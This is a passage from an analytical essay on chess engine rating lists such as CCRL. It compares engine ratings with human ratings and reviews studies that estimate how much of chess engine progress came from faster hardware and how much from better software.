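The opening book may have mattered as much as any of these adjustments. Kaufman had made a special book for Rybka that avoided easy draws, and thought Benjamin might have drawn several games against a normal one. *elo ratings in stockfish* (2021) contains two conflicting estimates for another engine, Shredder 12. Frank Quisinsky, who runs engine tournaments, had collected its games against people over many years and calculated a rating of 2728. Kaufman started from engine lists and the old matches against Kasparov and Kramnik, and arrived at about 2900. The only explanation Kaufman could think of was that people at home played against varied openings, while the champions had faced highly optimised books.

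Only one of these comparisons measures how far gaps shrink. Kaufman organised many handicap matches pitting grandmasters against Rybka and later against Komodo. Komodo was rated about 300 points above the Rybka versions he had used on the engine lists, but it did only about 200 points better against grandmasters. The second gap is 67% of the first, which is close to Laskos's rule. Both gaps are round estimates, though, and Kaufman thought that faster hardware might make the 300-point gap larger.

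The matches were also short, and their conditions varied. In *The Dzindzi – Rybka 3 Handicap Match* (2008), Kaufman reported that Rybka beat Roman Dzindzichashvili 2.5–1.5 after starting each game without its f-pawn. The players had 30 minutes each plus 20 seconds a move, and Kaufman conceded that a standard time limit might have changed the result. Later that year, Rybka played eight games against Vadim Milov, a grandmaster rated above 2700, but only two were regular chess. To derive ratings from the other six, one must also estimate how much each handicap is worth.

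### How far ahead the best engines are

Most of the evidence from slow games is for engines rated 2500 to 3000 on CCRL. The linear conversion rules cross at 2800, so they give similar results in that range, and a few dozen games cannot show which is more accurate. For an engine rated 3600, the conversions in the table range from 3130 to 3480, and no set of classical games against people can narrow that range.

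Even the lowest figure is far above any human rating. An engine at 3130 would score about 81% against Carlsen at his peak, and one at 3360 about 94%. People do worse in blitz. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, scored about one point in 20 games against full-strength Komodo running on a single thread. From that result, Kaufman estimated Komodo's FIDE blitz rating at about 3400.

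The conversions also keep the engines in CCRL's order, and Kaufman's results with Rybka and Komodo are consistent with that order. Engines close together on the list might still rank differently against human opponents, because a good opening book or a style that avoids draws would matter more.

Games between engines also indicate how far the top engines have moved beyond grandmasters. In 2022 Kaufman ran 1,000-game blitz matches between Rybka 2.3.2a and newer engines that started each game without a knight. This Rybka was nearly the same version that had beaten Benjamin 7–1. Komodo Dragon scored 37% against it and Stockfish 29.25%.

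## How researchers have used the lists to separate software from hardware

The rating gap between an old engine and a new one on a CCRL list mostly reflects better software, but the lists don't measure the gain from faster hardware. Researchers who want to know what share of chess progress came from faster computers have to find out elsewhere how many points extra computing adds, and much of their disagreement comes from how they do this.

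### Grace's 2013 estimate

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace studied how fast algorithms improve, as a guide to how fast future AI might improve. She found that chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades. The evidence on hardware was very noisy, but she thought it was consistent with hardware accounting for about half of the gain.

Grace used CCRL to confirm that better software had contributed to engines' progress. David Levy and Monty Newborn had estimated in 1991 that a sixfold speedup lets an engine search one level deeper, and that each level is worth 200 rating points. To support this, they noted that the best programs of 1978 to 1989 had gained 200 points for each level that faster hardware added. Grace objected that this would mean software made roughly no progress in those years.

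On CCRL's equal hardware, Rybka 1.1, the best engine in 2006, had 2892 points and Rybka 4.1 had 3102. Grace gives the gap as 204 points, though the two ratings differ by 210. Komodo CCT, the top engine on the same number of processors, stood 256 points above Rybka 1.1, a gain of about 37 points a year from software alone. Grace did not extend this rate to earlier decades because nearly all of the gain seemed to have come in one jump.

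Grace also used CCRL to interpret a jump on SSDF's older Swedish list. At the end of 2008, SSDF moved some of its programs from a 1200 MHz Athlon to a quad-core Q6600. Deep Rybka 3 took the top spot at the same time, so the SSDF record alone could not show whether the new computer or the new engine had raised the top rating. CCRL and CEGT had not changed their hardware, and their top ratings jumped too, so the new Rybka was stronger. But SSDF's jump was about 120 points larger than theirs, which matched the average gain among programs on the SSDF list. Grace concluded that the new hardware and the new engine had each produced a large jump.

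She then tried to divide the 120 points. The new machine had twice the clock speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. CCRL's ratings for different builds of Rybka suggested 30 to 60 points for each doubling of processors and about 30 for the move to 64 bits. Two doublings of cores and the 64-bit system would account for 90 to 150 points, which leaves at most 30 for clock speed. That is at most half the forum rule of 60 points per doubling of speed, though Grace considered the two close.

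The share of progress credited to hardware depends heavily on how many rating points a doubling in computer speed adds. If computers double in speed every two years and engines gain 50 points a year in total, hardware accounts for 30% of progress at 30 points per doubling and 60% at 60 points. Levy and Newborn's estimate works out at 77 points per doubling, which would make the share 77%. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) write that, for chess, Grace took the value of a hardware doubling from the literature and credited software with whatever Moore's law does not explain. They say that such estimates need a lot of judgment. The research group AI Impacts repeats her overall conclusion "with low confidence" in *Trends in algorithmic progress*.

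Grace's finding about the most recent years has held up less well. She described decades of steady improvement, a large jump in 2008 and "no progress since". Her graph of CCRL's top ratings did rise near the end. Banks had told her that the late jumps most likely came from CCRL's experiments with its rating method, which its testers argued over in 2012, so it was reasonable to discount them. But her own figures put Komodo 46 points above Rybka 4.1, so progress had slowed rather than stopped.

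Progress soon sped up again. On CCRL's list of May 2022, Stockfish 15 stood 409 points above Stockfish 4, which came out in the year of Grace's report, a gain of 45 points a year on one processor. One forum member, in *SF Progression since Fishtest inception*, thought that probably only the rise from Rybka 1 to Rybka 3 had matched Stockfish's pace since the launch of Fishtest, its developers' shared testing system. Grace had taken the pause as a reason to doubt that open-source engines had sped up progress. Stockfish is open source, but that doesn't prove that openness caused its later gains.

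### Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13

Eight years later, Paul Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, offered up to $10,000 for an experiment that would run old engines on new hardware and new engines on old hardware. Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, tried the first half. An attempt with the 1990s program Rebel 6.0 failed because Stockfish won all 1,000 games, and a perfect score cannot be converted into a rating gap. Hippke then used Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13, which are about eight years apart.

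Hippke measured the hardware progress of those years by comparing two good desktop processors, one from each end of the period and both under $1,000. The older was an Intel i7-4770K, which CCRL now uses as its reference machine, and the newer was an AMD 5950X. Running Stockfish on all cores, they search about 10 million and 78 million positions a second, a gain of roughly eight times. Hippke then played matches in which the old version of Stockfish got more time than the new one. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much computation to match Stockfish 13, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times as much computation closed 189 points of the gap.

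CCRL rated the two versions 379 points apart, while the gap was 631 points in the Stockfish team's self-tests, in which new versions play older ones. Hippke attributed 189 points to computing, which is 50% of the CCRL gap and 30% of the self-test gap. He concluded that computing explains 30–50% of progress in chess and algorithms explain the rest.

This uses the wrong denominator. The 379 points are a gap at equal hardware, so they all come from software, and the 189 points from faster processors should be added to them. An up-to-date engine on an up-to-date computer gained about 379 + 189 = 568 points in those years, and hardware's share was 189/568, or a third. With the self-test figure it would be 189/820, or 23%. Earlier that month, in the comments under Christiano's post, Hippke had correctly counted the two gains separately, with 700 points for software and 375 for hardware, which also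 makes hardware's share about a third.

The matches support a share of this size without any rating list. A factor of 32 is five doublings and a factor of eight is three, so hardware supplied three of the eight doublings, or 37.5%. The matches also show that the self-test figure is on a different scale from the 189 points. The first three doublings closed 63 points each. If the whole gap were 631 points, the last two would have had to close 221 each, although each doubling of computing normally gains less than the one before. Even a gap of 379 points would require 95 from each of the last two.

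All of these matches were fast, at 30 seconds a game or less. Hippke expected slower games to give similar results but did not test this.

The post also gets CCRL's hardware history wrong. It says CCRL moved from a Pentium 90 through several other machines to an Athlon 1200, an Athlon 4600 and the i7-4770K. CCRL did not exist in the days of the Pentium 90, and Grace's account gives the Athlon 1200 to SSDF and the Athlon 64 X2 4600+ to CCRL. Hippke seems to have combined the two histories. The mistake does not affect the 379 points, but it led Hippke to miss useful evidence. Hippke searched CCRL's Blitz list for an old engine on modern hardware and found none, believing that the rating of Fritz 5.32, from 1997, came from a Pentium 90. The list was full of such cases because of CCRL's time scaling.

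### Why self-tests give larger gains

Other tests of Stockfish show a similar gap between self-tests and CCRL. The Stockfish project's wiki page *Useful data* has results for versions 7 to 15 in games of five seconds a side plus 0.05 seconds a move. Version 15 was 468 to 564 points stronger than version 8 in these games, depending on the set of openings. In CCRL's one-processor ratings of May 2022, the same two versions were 229 points apart.

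Part of the difference comes from the speed of the games. Computer Chess Index (2026) gives Stockfish's gain from version 9 to version 18 as 470 points in short games, 338 in long ones and 268 in very long ones. How the developers select changes may also contribute. They keep a change if it helps Stockfish beat its previous version, which could favour changes that work especially well against Stockfish.

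The gains reported for a single release can differ widely, as they do for Stockfish 12, the first version with a neural network. Schröder collected three of the gains below in *ELO progression by year, period 2006-2021* (2021), after another forum member was surprised that the neural network had produced no visible jump in the yearly ratings. GRL is another engine rating list.

| Source | Games | Gain from Stockfish 11 to 12 |
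|---|---|---|
| CCRL | 40/15 | 43 |
| Computer Chess Index | Very long | 90 |
| CEGT | 40/20 | 95 |
| Computer Chess Index | Long | 105 |
| GRL | 40/2 | 116 |
| Computer Chess Index | Short | 168 |
| Stockfish wiki | 5 seconds plus 0.05 a move | 174–217 |

Schröder put CCRL's low figure down to BayesElo, since CEGT and GRL use Ordo.

Recent papers that cite such gains usually give one number. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026), an economics paper on why human players draw more often, treats Stockfish 12 as a sudden improvement of roughly 130 points. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that a new network design made the engine Leela more than 100 points stronger. For comparison, it gives Stockfish's gain over the 14 months from version 16 to version 17 as about 46 points, but on Computer Chess Index the same gain is only 7 to 17 points. *PAWN* (2026) compares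 the first Stockfish, rated 2747, with Stockfish 18, rated 3692, but takes the two ratings from different sources, so the 945-point gap may include a difference between scales.

### Software that suits bigger computers

Besides better software and bigger computers, Christiano's post adds a third factor, software that is better adapted to bigger computers. Programmers design an engine for the machines of their day. In the 1990s those machines had little memory and usually one processor, and programmers had no reason to make an engine play well with a thousand times as much computing power. When engines are compared on modern hardware, the measured software progress therefore includes both the newer engine's better ideas and its better use of large amounts of computing power.

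Christiano proposed two matches to separate improvement in the software from its adaptation to newer hardware. The first runs the old engine on its original hardware and measures how little computing power the new engine needs to beat it. The second runs the new engine on modern hardware and measures how much computing power the old engine needs to keep up. Christiano imagined that the new engine might need only 1% of the old hardware's computing power, while the old engine might need 10,000 times that of the new hardware. The first match measures improvement at the task the old engine was built for, while the second also includes the new engine's adaptation to modern hardware.

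Hippke had already done something like the first match in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020). By limiting how many positions Stockfish 8 could search, Hippke estimated that it would reach 2850 points on a 100 MHz 486 from 1994, which was about Garry Kasparov's rating when he lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. The better software was equivalent to 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, though less on machines of the 386 era. The comparison with Kasparov treats engine and human ratings as equal, which may be roughly right near 2800.

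Christiano later used Hippke's graphs to compare Stockfish 8 with the version of Fritz that won the 1995 world computer championship. Modern software could have won that event with about one-fiftieth of the computing Fritz used, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of far more than 1,000. Software had therefore mattered several times less than hardware for reaching the 1995 level. Christiano thought software had mattered more for reaching the 2015 level, because the old programs could hardly get there with any amount of computing.

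The same effect appears between recent versions of Stockfish. According to the Stockfish wiki, Stockfish 14 needs about six times as much time as Stockfish 17 to play equally well in games of 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds a move, and about 16 times as much in games of 60 seconds plus 0.6. The second factor appears to be an extrapolation, since the largest handicap in the published results is eight times, and Stockfish 17 still led by 46 points at that handicap with unbalanced openings. With balanced openings and equal time, Stockfish 17's lead fell from 108 points in the shorter games to 72 in the longer ones, while the compute-equivalent gain, the extra computing that the old version needs to catch up, more than doubled.

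Christiano chose Stockfish 8 for the Fritz comparison because it has no neural network. Training a network takes a great deal of computing before the first game, and neither a handicap match nor a CCRL rating counts that computing. Testing also takes computing. According to *Chessformer*, the Stockfish project uses thousands of processor cores to test more than 10,000 possible improvements a year. Some of what CCRL records as software progress therefore depended on cheaper hardware during development.

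### A regression without CCRL

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, gave hardware a much larger role. They compared the strength and computing power of programs from 1957 to 2019, using results against people up to 2006 and results from the World Computer Chess Championship after that. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points, or about 73 per doubling. Differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in strength, and everything else, including better algorithms, accounted for the remaining 12%.

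Newer programs had better software and ran on faster computers, and a regression of strength on computing power attributes to hardware any software improvement that arrived at the same time. The 88% is therefore not hardware's share of progress. In CCRL's equal-hardware ratings, Stockfish gained 45 points a year between 2013 and 2022, more than the 37.6 points a year that Thompson and colleagues found for hardware and software together. The periods and rating scales differ, but if software contributed only 12% of progress, it should have added about five points a year.

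Doubling the computing also adds fewer points the more an engine already has. In the discussion under Christiano's post, Hippke put the gain per doubling at 300 points for very small amounts of computing, 70 in the range where engines usually play and 30 after about ten doublings. A single slope for 1957 to 2019 averages over these gains.

### Converting points into computing

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, worked in the other direction and turned Stockfish's rating gains into savings in computing. If a new version is ΔE points stronger, they take its gain in efficiency to be

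exp(ΔE / 143).

The constant, 142.987 before rounding, matches a rule on the Stockfish wiki that a 1% speedup adds 1.43 points in the slower of the developers' two standard tests. The wiki recommends that rule only for speedups below about 5%.

For larger speedups the formula can be far off. In one test on the wiki, eight times the thinking time added 218 points, but the formula gives 143 × ln 8 = 297. In the slower games with unbalanced openings, Stockfish 17 beat Stockfish 14 by 164 points at equal time. By the formula, that lead is equivalent to a threefold speedup, but Stockfish 14 was still behind when given eight times as much time.

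Applied to Hippke's two versions, the formula gives very different answers for the two rating gaps:

- CCRL: exp(379/143) ≈ 14 times
- Self-tests: exp(631/143) ≈ 82 times

The matches themselves gave 32. The CCRL calculation is only an illustration, because its constant comes from self-tests and a speedup may also add fewer points on CCRL than in self-tests. If every gain on CCRL were 60% of its self-test size, the right constant for the list would be about 86, and 379 points would again mean 82 times. Converting list ratings properly requires measuring how many points extra computing adds on the same list.

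Erdil and colleagues wanted the efficiency series in order to estimate the returns to research. Their model is

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ,

where A is Stockfish's efficiency and I is the research effort, for which they used the number of tests completed on Fishtest each day. θ is a constant, β measures how much harder progress gets as the engine improves, and λ measures how strongly progress responds to extra effort. In the long run, efficiency grows r = λ/β times as fast as effort. Between 2013 and 2024 efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, and simply dividing the two gives 2.4. Fitting the full model to the data gave 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15, so efficiency would grow somewhat more slowly than effort. They caution that developers may run more tests when progress looks promising, which would bias the result.

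The estimate also depends on self-test points. Under the formula, Hippke's 631 points over eight years mean that efficiency grew 55% a year, the rate Erdil and colleagues found, while CCRL's 379 points mean it grew 33%. If every gain in Erdil and colleagues' series shrank in the same proportion and the constant stayed at 143, r would fall from 0.825 to about 0.5.
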